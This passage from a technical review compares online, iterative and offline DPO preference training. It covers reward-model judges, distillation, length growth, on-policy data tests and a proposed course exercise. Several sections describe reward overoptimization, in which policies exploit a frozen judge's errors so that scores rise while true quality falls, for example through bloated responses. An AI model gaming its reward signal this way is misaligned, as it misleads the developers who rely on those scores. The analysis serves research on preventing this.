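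3. A preference dataset can therefore be large enough to train a good judge but too small to train an equally good policy directly.
4. Online training looks for a policy that does well according to this simple judge, whereas offline training has to search among all policies.

A maze illustrates why judging responses may be easier to learn than generating them. A judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every point, from any starting position. A few labeled routes might be enough to train the judge but not the policy.

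This account explains the puzzle and is consistent with the data processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but a learner may use only part of it. If a reward model uses more of that information than offline DPO does, the policy can learn the additional information from the reward model's outputs.

Sampling is then a practical way to find what the judge prefers. The reward model's scores already determine the best policy, so a perfect search would not need samples from the policy. But summaries in Song and colleagues' experiments can be up to 53 tokens long, and with the Pythia models' vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible texts of that length. Sampling from the policy narrows the search to texts it might plausibly write.

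As the argument predicts, the reward models judged held-out pairs more accurately than DPO policies used as judges, and they were better at picking the best response from a larger group. Much smaller reward models picked responses about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

The comparison of sizes fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, but the human labels may instead be so noisy that no reward model, however large, can learn more from them. The comparison also provides no evidence about tasks where judging is hard, such as checking a long mathematical proof.

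### Giving an offline policy the judge's knowledge

If the separate judge is responsible for the gain, an offline policy might benefit from it too. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained Pythia policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on single-exchange conversations from Anthropic's HH data. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model relabeled the pairs and served as the gold judge.

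Iterative DPO used a separate reward model, which the paper calls an explicit preference model. It started from the same SFT model as the policy and was trained once on these pairs. The policy then went through three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. It generated eight responses per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO with both sizes of policy.

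A DPO policy also contains an implicit preference model, because its log-ratios rank responses. The explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the gold judge's than the implicit model's were, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the two models turn text into a score. The 1.4-billion-parameter explicit model produces one number per response, using an output layer with about 2,000 adjustable weights. The implicit model adds up log-ratios for every token, using an output layer with about 103 million weights. When the researchers randomized the training labels, the implicit model memorized them almost perfectly within three epochs, while the explicit model stayed at chance.

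A bound on a preference model's error supports the argument. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the model could learn and falls as the number of comparisons increases. It isn't presented as a precise prediction for large neural networks.

Their offline method, DP3O, gives the policy the explicit model's probabilities instead of only the names of the winners. If $\hat p$ is the explicit model's probability that the chosen response is better, and $p_\theta$ is the one implied by the policy, the loss is

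$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -t \log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p,$$

averaged over all pairs. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ relies entirely on the explicit model. For a pair with $\hat p = 0.6$, DPO would keep pushing the policy's probability toward 1. With $\alpha = 0$, DP3O stops at 0.6, so the policy doesn't become too confident about a close decision. This is distillation, in which one model learns from another model's probabilities.

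The researchers compared the methods with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The score is the average of two win rates by the gold judge, one against the SFT model's responses and one against the chosen responses in the dataset:

| Method | Responses | Source of the training signal | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Dataset labels | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
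| DP3O | Fixed | Dataset labels and explicit model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, implicit judge | Fresh | Policy's own log-ratios | 66.8% | Not reported |
| Iterative DPO, explicit judge | Fresh | Explicit model's verdicts | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | Fresh | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.3% | Not reported |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and closed about half of the performance gap between offline and iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's, which seems generous for this experiment because the two methods still differ by 4.7 points. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, they report that DP3O performed comparably in about half the time.

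DP3O's gain depends on the quality of the labels used to train the explicit model. When the researchers flipped 30% or 45% of the labels, every method they compared got worse. DP3O had the highest win rate under these conditions, while iterative DPO fell far below offline DPO at 45%.

Iterative DPO didn't outperform single-pass offline DPO right away. After two rounds, its win rate was 61.8%, slightly below offline DPO's, because it had used only two-thirds of the prompts.

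### Do these explanations compete?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that fresh responses and a separate judge each help. Fresh responses with the policy as its own judge raised the win rate by 3.5 points over offline DPO, and using the explicit model as the judge added another 5.9 points. On fixed responses, the explicit model's probabilities added 4.7 points. How much each factor contributed is uncertain, because iterative DPO also picked the best and worst of eight responses, which probably made its pairs more informative than the original ones. The results cover only one small dataset.

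Coverage and easier judging can work together. The reward model learns a preference rule from the old labels, and fresh responses let the policy learn that rule on the text it now writes, where it matters most. DP3O distills the same rule into the policy using only old responses, which may be why it closed only half the gap. New human labels can correct errors in the rule, which fresh samples and distillation can't do alone.

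Coverage also explains why, in Tajwar and colleagues' artificial tasks, fresh samples helped when the best responses were unusually short but made little difference when they were of average length. The starting model already wrote good responses more often in the second case. Easier judging doesn't explain the difference, because judging by length is simple in both cases.

Researchers disagree about why a frozen judge helps. Song and colleagues emphasize control of the KL divergence, while Swamy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues emphasize the judge. Swamy and colleagues accept that poor regularization contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, partly because adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap.

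Swamy and colleagues also differ from Zhang and colleagues on what makes judging easier. Swamy and colleagues attribute it mainly to the task, because the rule for a good summary is simpler than the rule for writing one. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the model's output layer. Their test with random labels supports this explanation, because the two models still behaved differently when the labels contained no simple rule to find. If the output layer is the main cause, a separate reward model could help even on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

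The pairs in Google DeepMind's shuffled data offered both broad coverage and a separate judge's knowledge, yet training on them with the IPO loss did little to close the gap on most of the datasets. None of these accounts fully explains this result or why the timing of a response should matter.

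## When repeated rounds help little or do harm

Fresh samples improved the policy in most of the experiments so far, but not all. Ai2 saw little or no benefit from online DPO while developing Tülu 3, and Google's online policies did worse than offline DPO on summarization when a small model judged the pairs. Researchers usually blame the judge for such failures. The starting model and the quality of the chosen responses can also cause them, and few experiments separate these causes.

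### How selection magnifies a judge's mistakes

Google DeepMind found that a frozen reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. Sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score makes this worse, because that response is often one the reward model scored too high.

Suppose that a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 responses then has a score 2.18 above average, but only half of that lead, 1.09, is true quality, and the rest is error. Now suppose the policy has changed and the standard deviation of the errors has doubled. The winner's score rises to 3.44 above average, while its true quality falls to 0.69. A developer who looks only at the scores would think that selection had improved.

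Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold judge and labeled the data for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The training judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, the gold score followed

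$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the starting policy has a score of zero. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence that cancels the whole gain. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

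The models in that study are now old, and each reward model stayed fixed during training, whereas Meta and Anthropic kept updating theirs.

### Longer responses in every round

Length is the easiest of these errors to observe. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. All prompts came from Nectar, a public preference dataset, as did the two responses to each prompt in the first round. In later rounds, the latest model generated both responses and also became the new reference model. The same 34-billion-parameter reward model judged the responses each time.

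After three rounds, the average response on AlpacaEval was 2.7 times as long as GPT-4 Preview's and four times as long as the starting model's. Many of these long answers contained pointless repetition. Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with a length term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, m + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ was 0.02. Before the first update, $m$ is zero. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the value inside $\sigma$ is then 2, and the pair's weight in the update is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large.

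| Training | AlpacaEval, raw win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first dataset only | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length term | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with length term | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The length term, which the researchers used only from the second round on, kept responses about as long as GPT-4 Preview's. It lowered the raw win rate by 7.3 points but raised the length-adjusted rate by 5.0. More epochs on the first dataset brought no significant gain, so extra training on the same data doesn't explain the later rounds' gains.

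On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, a single round of DPO scored highest. It led the length-controlled model by only 1.4 points, and the paper gives no error estimates. But the three-round model without the length term scored four points lower than the single-round model, although its raw AlpacaEval win rate was almost twice as high. Whether extra rounds appear to help or do harm can therefore depend on the benchmark.

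Controlling length didn't prevent the model's arithmetic from getting worse either. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% at the start to 73.7% after round 1, then fell to 66.4% after round 2 and 65.8% after round 3. Yet the reward model's average score rose from −5.28 for the round-1 model's responses to −4.31 for the round-2 model's. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar loss in mathematics when they trained only on chat prompts.

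Liu and colleagues show that the length term works, but they don't show why the responses grew longer. The reward model may have scored long answers higher, or DPO may have exaggerated a small difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. Comparing the reward model's scores for short and long answers of equal quality would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Danish tasks on which offline DPO did better

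Two papers from 2026 report poor results from online DPO and attribute them to the judge. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained models in several European languages without collecting preferences in those languages. For their offline method, EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. For each prompt, the chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one that scored closest to two standard deviations below the average.

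One study compared offline DPO with online DPO on seven Danish tasks, such as reading comprehension, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and answering questions from a citizenship test. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 updates and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more from one measurement to the next.

The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop. The online policy keeps generating new responses and training on the reward model's scores for them, so it can find and exploit whatever the reward model overrates. Offline DPO uses the reward model only once, to score responses from the starting model.

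The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Both methods used the same reward model, and the paper doesn't report a run with a better or worse one, or how accurate the reward model was on the online policy's responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a frozen external reward model, yet their online policies did far better than their offline ones, so an external reward model alone is not enough to make online training fail.

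Online DPO also drew fewer samples, 16 responses per prompt against 64 for offline DPO, because of limited computing power. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 averages 1.77. The chance that at least one response scores more than two standard deviations below the mean is 77% with 64 samples and 31% with 16. If online DPO picked its pairs by the same rule as offline DPO, its chosen responses were worse on average and closer in score to the rejected ones, however accurate the judge was.

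The effect is also small. In the paper's main results, offline DPO on Danish data improved the same average by 1.0 point instead of 0.6, so similar runs differ by about as much as the two methods did. In another experiment, pairs written by a different, smaller model raised the Danish average by 1.7 points. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call the online result suggestive, not a general claim. Their comparison leaves out open-ended writing, which a reward model trained on chat preferences should affect most.

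### A weak model as the judge

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models to replace most human annotators. Their judges had 125 million or 500 million parameters and learned from about 30% of a dataset's human labels. The judge then labeled the remaining pairs for a larger model, which trained on them with DPO. Each pair had a weight according to the judge's confidence:

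$$w = 2\,\sigma(s_c - s_r) - 1,$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the judge's scores for the chosen and the rejected response. A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

On fixed pairs, the weighted method with the larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters) beat DPO trained on all the human labels on every dataset compared. On the full HH data, a gold reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the SFT model's in 75.2% of cases, compared with 72.7% after training on human labels.

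The researchers then used the weak judge for online DPO, with and without the confidence weights. Both versions did substantially worse than online DPO with a dedicated reward model. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift. The weak judge had learned only from the old pairs, and the larger model kept writing responses that differed from the ones in those pairs.

This experiment changes the judge while keeping the training online, so it supports the view that the judge matters. But it doesn't show that the judge got worse during training. A dedicated reward model may have been better from the start, on old and new responses alike. The 500-million-parameter judge agreed with human labels on only 62.5% of fixed pairs on average, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge trained the same way reached only 65.7%. To demonstrate distribution shift, researchers would have to measure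 the same judge's accuracy on old and new responses, using the same source of correct labels for both.

The result means that a judge good enough for one fixed dataset may not be good enough for repeated rounds. It doesn't mean that offline DPO beats online DPO in general, since both online methods in the comparison used fresh samples.

Confidence weights can't solve this, because a judge can be confident and wrong. In one example from the paper, a user asked for help avoiding taxes. Both candidate responses were irrelevant, and one just told the user to download something with a browser. The weak judge chose that response with a confidence of 0.9999, while the human annotator preferred the other, so a weighted loss would give this pair almost full weight.

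Guo and colleagues changed only the judge's size in their summarization experiment, so their results are better evidence about the judge. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment with deliberately flipped labels supports the same conclusion.

### When the model isn't ready for its own samples

A good judge helps little if none of the policy's responses are good. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each on UltraFeedback's prompts. In each round, the two responses to a prompt came either from UltraFeedback (off-policy) or from the model itself (on-policy). PairRM, a small preference model, labeled all the pairs.

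These are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates:

| Source of responses | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
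| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

The relative effectiveness of on-policy data is the gain from training on a model's own responses divided by the gain from training on UltraFeedback's, starting from the same model. In the first round, Llama 3 gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from UltraFeedback's, so on-policy data was 3.0 times as effective. Zephyr gained 5.58 points from its own responses and 12.65 from UltraFeedback's, so on-policy data was only 0.44 times as effective.

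Zephyr scored 33.3 after one round on UltraFeedback's responses and a second on its own. Two rounds on its own responses brought it only to 19.2, although that schedule is closer to what people usually mean by iterative DPO. Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, did best with its own responses in both rounds.

Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses. Second rounds after this on-policy training raised its win rate, but only to just below where it had started. These changes are small enough that some may be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 6% has a standard error of up to 0.8 points.

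Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the preference injection stage, the model has not yet learned the judge's preferences and rarely writes responses the judge would rate highly, and it learns most from diverse responses. In the preference fine-tuning stage, the model can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality examples close to the best it can do.

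One experiment trained Zephyr on Llama 3's responses to the same prompts, to test whether the data's diversity and quality matter apart from its source. These responses were off-policy for Zephyr, higher in quality than UltraFeedback's and less diverse. In the first round, they raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, however, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama 3's responses, 3.0 with UltraFeedback again and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses.

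The result is consistent with the two-stage idea, but it comes from one model and one alternative dataset. Two responses from the same model may also differ less in quality than two from different models, which could explain part of Llama 3's weak first-round effect.

### Testing the data before training

Sun and colleagues also propose a test that shows which data to use before any training takes place. It works as follows:

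1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current policy and two from the fixed dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of all comparisons that the policy's responses win.
4. If the share is above 0.5, train on the policy's own responses. Otherwise, train on the fixed dataset.

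The paper's description of the score swaps the two sources, but its algorithm and published values fit the version above.

Before training, Llama 3's share was 0.62, Zephyr's was 0.40 and Phi-2's was 0.23. Zephyr's rose to 0.66 after a round on UltraFeedback, and on-policy data worked better for it from then on. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia 6.9B stayed below 0.5 throughout and did better with UltraFeedback's responses. Across all five models, the test correctly identified the better source in 14 of 15 comparisons.

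That record is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the five models stayed on the same side of 0.5 throughout. Only Zephyr crossed it, and the one wrong prediction was about Zephyr. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr's share was 0.58, but training next on UltraFeedback's responses added 8.5 points, while training on its own added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues explain that Zephyr's responses were worse, winning only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's when adjusted for length. If so, a judge's preference for longer responses can distort the test as well as the training.

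A high share doesn't guarantee stable training either. With SLiC-HF, another preference loss, in place of DPO, Llama 3 reached 28.9 after a round on UltraFeedback. The test result then favored on-policy data, but the score fell to 12.7 with that data. The test was correct in the other eight comparisons with this loss.

The test measures whether the judge prefers the policy's responses to the ones already available, so the result depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model. The word "stage" is therefore slightly misleading, since the same model can be in the injection stage when compared with excellent outside responses and in the fine-tuning stage when compared with poor ones.

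### Better chosen responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the researchers argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than anything else about the pairs. They work out which policy minimizes the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

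If a response appears twice as often among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies its probability by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ before scaling all the probabilities to add up to one. A response that never appears in the data gets no direct signal.

For the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers then trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO on different combinations. With UltraFeedback's prompts, they found these length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores:

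| Varying the chosen response (rejected: worst) | Score | Varying the rejected response (chosen: best) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8 | High | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | Medium | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | 36.5 | Worst | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by at most 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the chosen responses were identical.

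This partly conflicts with Sun and colleagues' results, in which Zephyr at first learned less from Llama 3's better responses than from UltraFeedback's more varied ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* drew responses at every quality level from a mixed pool and started from a model with more extensive SFT. Response quality may matter most once the model has seen enough variety.

The chosen responses also don't set a firm upper limit on how good the policy can become. DPO improved OLMo 3 Think even when the chosen responses were so weak that SFT on them made it worse. DPO's formula allows this because a small $\beta$ lets the policy go well beyond the chosen responses in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones.

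### Fresh rejected responses alone

The paper also examines a limited kind of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates only the rejected ones. The researchers prove that, for small $\beta$, this method is nearly the same as continued SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

The reason is a property of probabilities. DPO lowers the probability of each rejected response. If the policy itself wrote those responses, then averaged over everything it might write, the updates cancel:

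$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

At small $\beta$, all pairs have nearly the same weight, so training does little except raise the probability of the chosen responses. In the experiments, this kind of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval with UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8 for continued SFT. With the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

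Zhang, Basirat and Elliott cite this theorem to help explain why online DPO failed on the Danish tasks. But the theorem assumes fixed chosen responses, while their online policy wrote both responses in each pair. The chosen responses can then improve as the policy improves, which is the main reason to run another round.

Fresh rejected responses still helped in small amounts. The researchers replaced part of the fixed data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself:

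| Quality of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

Adding 10% on-policy data raised AlpacaEval results by 4.9 points when the chosen responses were good and by 1.9 when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain. GSM8K accuracy also rose slightly, while the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points when the chosen responses were good. The paper doesn't test shares above 20%, so it can't show at what share the benefit ends or the data becomes harmful.

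### Less variety with each round

A model that trains on its own best responses may also end up writing only one kind of response. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model answers in two equally common styles, and the judge prefers one of them 60% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that style by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so it uses the preferred style 98.3% of the time. If the developer then uses this policy as the new reference model and trains to the optimum again, the share rises to 99.97%.

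A slight preference has become a nearly fixed habit. Later rounds can't easily reverse it, because after the first round only about 3% of pairs contain both styles, so even a better judge would provide little training signal about the difference. Real training usually stops well before the exact optimum, so the habit would form more slowly than in this calculation.

The available measurements come mainly from mathematics. Entropy fell during Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs, and majority-answer scores on MATH500 stayed flat in Tu and colleagues' later rounds. Both results fit a loss of variety, but neither study measured how varied a chat model's responses were after several rounds, so we don't know how much of the slowdown in later rounds comes from lost variety.

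### Remedies and how well they work

Collecting new labels on new responses addresses the judge's mistakes most directly. Meta did this in every round, but the closest to a controlled test is Anthropic's experiment, in which a mix of old and newer comparisons worked better than old ones alone. A developer who can't afford to retrain the judge can still check its accuracy on newly labeled pairs. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline from one round to the next. The Danish and weak-judge experiments would have been much more informative with such a check.

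Mixing old and new data has more support, although the studies mixed them in different ways. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, adding a small share of fresh rejected responses improved a mostly fixed dataset. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr did best with outside responses in the first round and its own in the second. Meta brought back older samples when Llama 2 got worse at rhyming. Older data can add variety or restore a skill, but mixing doesn't always help. Llama 3 8B Instruct did better without outside responses.

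The evidence is clearest for length control, because Liu and colleagues compared three rounds with and without it. But it corrects only one bias, and GSM8K accuracy still fell. Adding math problems to the prompts would address that loss more directly, since mixed training preserved both skills in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

Early stopping means keeping the model from an earlier round when a later one is worse. The training judge's scores can't guide this decision, because they tend to rise even while quality falls. A separate judge is better, but only if it doesn't share the training judge's biases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's raw verdicts gave the model with bloated answers a win rate of 57.6%, against 50.3% for the length-controlled model, so a developer who relied on them would have kept the wrong one. The length-adjusted win rate reversed the order, and GSM8K,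 which needs no judge, had already shown a problem after the second round.

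## How to put a second round into a course exercise

A student who has finished a DPO assignment already has most of the code for a second round. Designing a comparison that shows whether the second round helped is harder. The exercise below is a new, untested proposal. Its smallest starting model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, comes from Stanford's CS224R project. A separate gold judge evaluates the results, as in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

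### Three runs from the same SFT model

The student makes an SFT model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and trains it with DPO three times. This size is large enough, since repeated rounds improved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Every run uses the same 4,000 prompts in the same shuffled order, with one pair per prompt, and makes 100 updates of 40 pairs each.

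For each prompt, a small reward model scores four responses. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Only the writers of the responses differ between runs:

| Run | Responses to the first 2,000 prompts | Responses to the other 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published responses | Other models | Other models |
| One batch | The SFT model | The SFT model |
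| Two rounds | The SFT model | The model after 50 updates |

Comparing the published-response run with the one-batch run shows how much the source of the responses matters, and comparing the one-batch run with the two-round run shows the effect of using new responses in the second round.

UltraFeedback is a convenient source of published responses because its original release has four for each prompt. The student should ignore the labels that come with these responses and score them with the same reward model as in the other runs. Otherwise, the published-response run would differ from the others in its judge as well as its responses. It also helps to pick prompts whose published responses fit within the 256-token limit on the student's own samples.

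Even then, the published responses differ from the student's in more than source. They are probably better and more varied, because much stronger models wrote many of them. A weak SFT model may learn more from them than from its own responses, as Zephyr did in Sun and colleagues' first round. The student can use Sun and colleagues' test before training to predict which source will work better, since the reward model will already have scored both sets.

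### Pseudocode for the two-round run

```
reference = load(sft_model)        # frozen in both rounds
policy    = copy(reference)
writer    = copy(reference)
optimizer = Adam(policy, constant learning rate)

for prompts in [first_2000, other_2000]:
    pairs = []
    for x in prompts:
        ys     = sample(writer, x, n=4, max_tokens=256)
        scores = [reward_model(x, y) for y in ys]
        pairs.append((x, ys[argmax(scores)], ys[argmin(scores)]))
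    for batch in split(pairs, 40):
        loss = dpo_loss(policy, reference, batch, beta=0.1)
        update(policy, optimizer, loss)
    writer = copy(policy)          # renewal
```

Deleting the last line gives the one-batch run, and replacing the call to `sample` with a lookup of the four published responses gives the published-response run. A grader can therefore check all three runs by reading one program.

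The one-batch and two-round runs are identical for the first 50 updates. The student can save the policy and the optimizer's state at that point and train the second half twice, once on the SFT model's responses and once on new responses from the saved policy. This saves a quarter of the response generation and ensures that an unlucky first half affects both runs equally.

The SFT model remains the reference model in round two. Replacing it with the round-one model would loosen the KL penalty, so we couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the looser penalty or the new responses.

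Students can make this change by accident. If the user doesn't supply a reference model, the online DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, uses a copy of the model being trained, according to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*. A student who loads the round-one model and relies on a default like this gets a new reference model.

The learning rate can cause a similar problem. By default, the same trainer lowers it steadily to zero over a run. If a student starts a separate training run for each round, the rate falls to zero after 50 updates and then jumps back up, whereas in the one-batch run it falls only once. A constant rate in all three runs avoids this.

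### Has the model changed enough to be worth sampling?

Sampling new responses for a second round can help only if the policy has changed by then. Zhang and colleagues used 4,700 prompts over three rounds in batches of 64, so each round had only about 24 updates. The gold judge preferred the policy's responses to the SFT model's in 53% of comparisons after the first round, 78% after the second and 84% after the third. The second round's responses therefore came from a model hardly better than the SFT model.

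The student should compare the policy after 50 updates with the SFT model on a few hundred spare prompts. If the policy wins only about half the time, the two-round run is nearly the same as the one-batch run. The student should then raise the learning rate or add prompts, making the same change in all three runs.

### A judge for training and a judge for testing

The training judge has to score 16,000 responses for each full set, so it should be small. A public reward model with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters is fast enough. The judge also needs to be reasonably accurate. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the training labels, iterative DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell each round, from 24% to 19% to 17%, while offline DPO's stayed at 52%.

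For the final test, the student can use Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward, the judge in the 2025 CS224R project. Stanford recommended a hosted version that came with 100,000 free calls. Testing the SFT model and the three trained models on 500 prompts takes 2,000 calls. Since this judge scores each response separately, those scores are enough to compare any two models.

Win rates from different judges aren't comparable. Hugging Face tested TRL's online DPO on summaries with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and reports a win rate of 62.6% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Its chart, which used an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, shows 54.2% for online DPO at this size. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini gave the lower figure, 74.2% against 79.6%.

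### What the exercise costs

One full set of the student's own responses contains at most $4{,}000 \times 4 \times 256 = 4.1$ million tokens. The one-batch and two-round runs each need one full set, but they share the first half, so the student generates at most 6.1 million tokens for both.

We can roughly estimate how long this takes from Zhang and colleagues' training times for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Iterative DPO took 1.12 hours longer than DP3O, which also needs a reward model but generates no responses. If that extra time went into generating and scoring eight responses to each of the 4,700 prompts, 16,000 responses would take 29 minutes. If the time for iterative DPO excludes reward model training, the better comparison is offline DPO, which took 0.92 hours. The difference is then 1.75 hours, and the estimate rises to 45 minutes. Assuming 2,000 tokens per second instead, a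 plausible guess for a small model on one GPU, the estimate is 34 minutes.

Training adds about two hours for two full runs and the extra half-run, since 4,000 pairs take 0.78 hours at the speed of their offline DPO run. With generation and scoring, one repetition takes roughly three hours and three take nine. If a rented H100 matched that speed, nine hours would cost $18 to $30 at the prices Stanford listed in June 2025. A model with 0.5 billion parameters should need less time.

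Much larger projects also fit on one GPU. Tu and colleagues estimate that their six rounds of DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about three days on a single 80 GB GPU.

### How big a difference counts

On 500 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. For the difference between two independently measured win rates, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.2 points. The two models therefore have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference, it would have to be about 9 points.

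Hugging Face's summarization results suggest how large a gain to expect. They are win rates against summaries written by people:

| Pythia model | SFT | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 21.0% | 42.2% | 54.2% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 27.0% | 51.7% | 74.6% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 31.6% | 70.1% | 79.6% |

Online DPO led by 9.5 to 22.9 points, but it used new responses at every update and a reward model as the judge, so the table doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Renewing the responses only once, halfway through training, will probably bring a smaller gain, perhaps too small to detect with independent measurements on 500 prompts.

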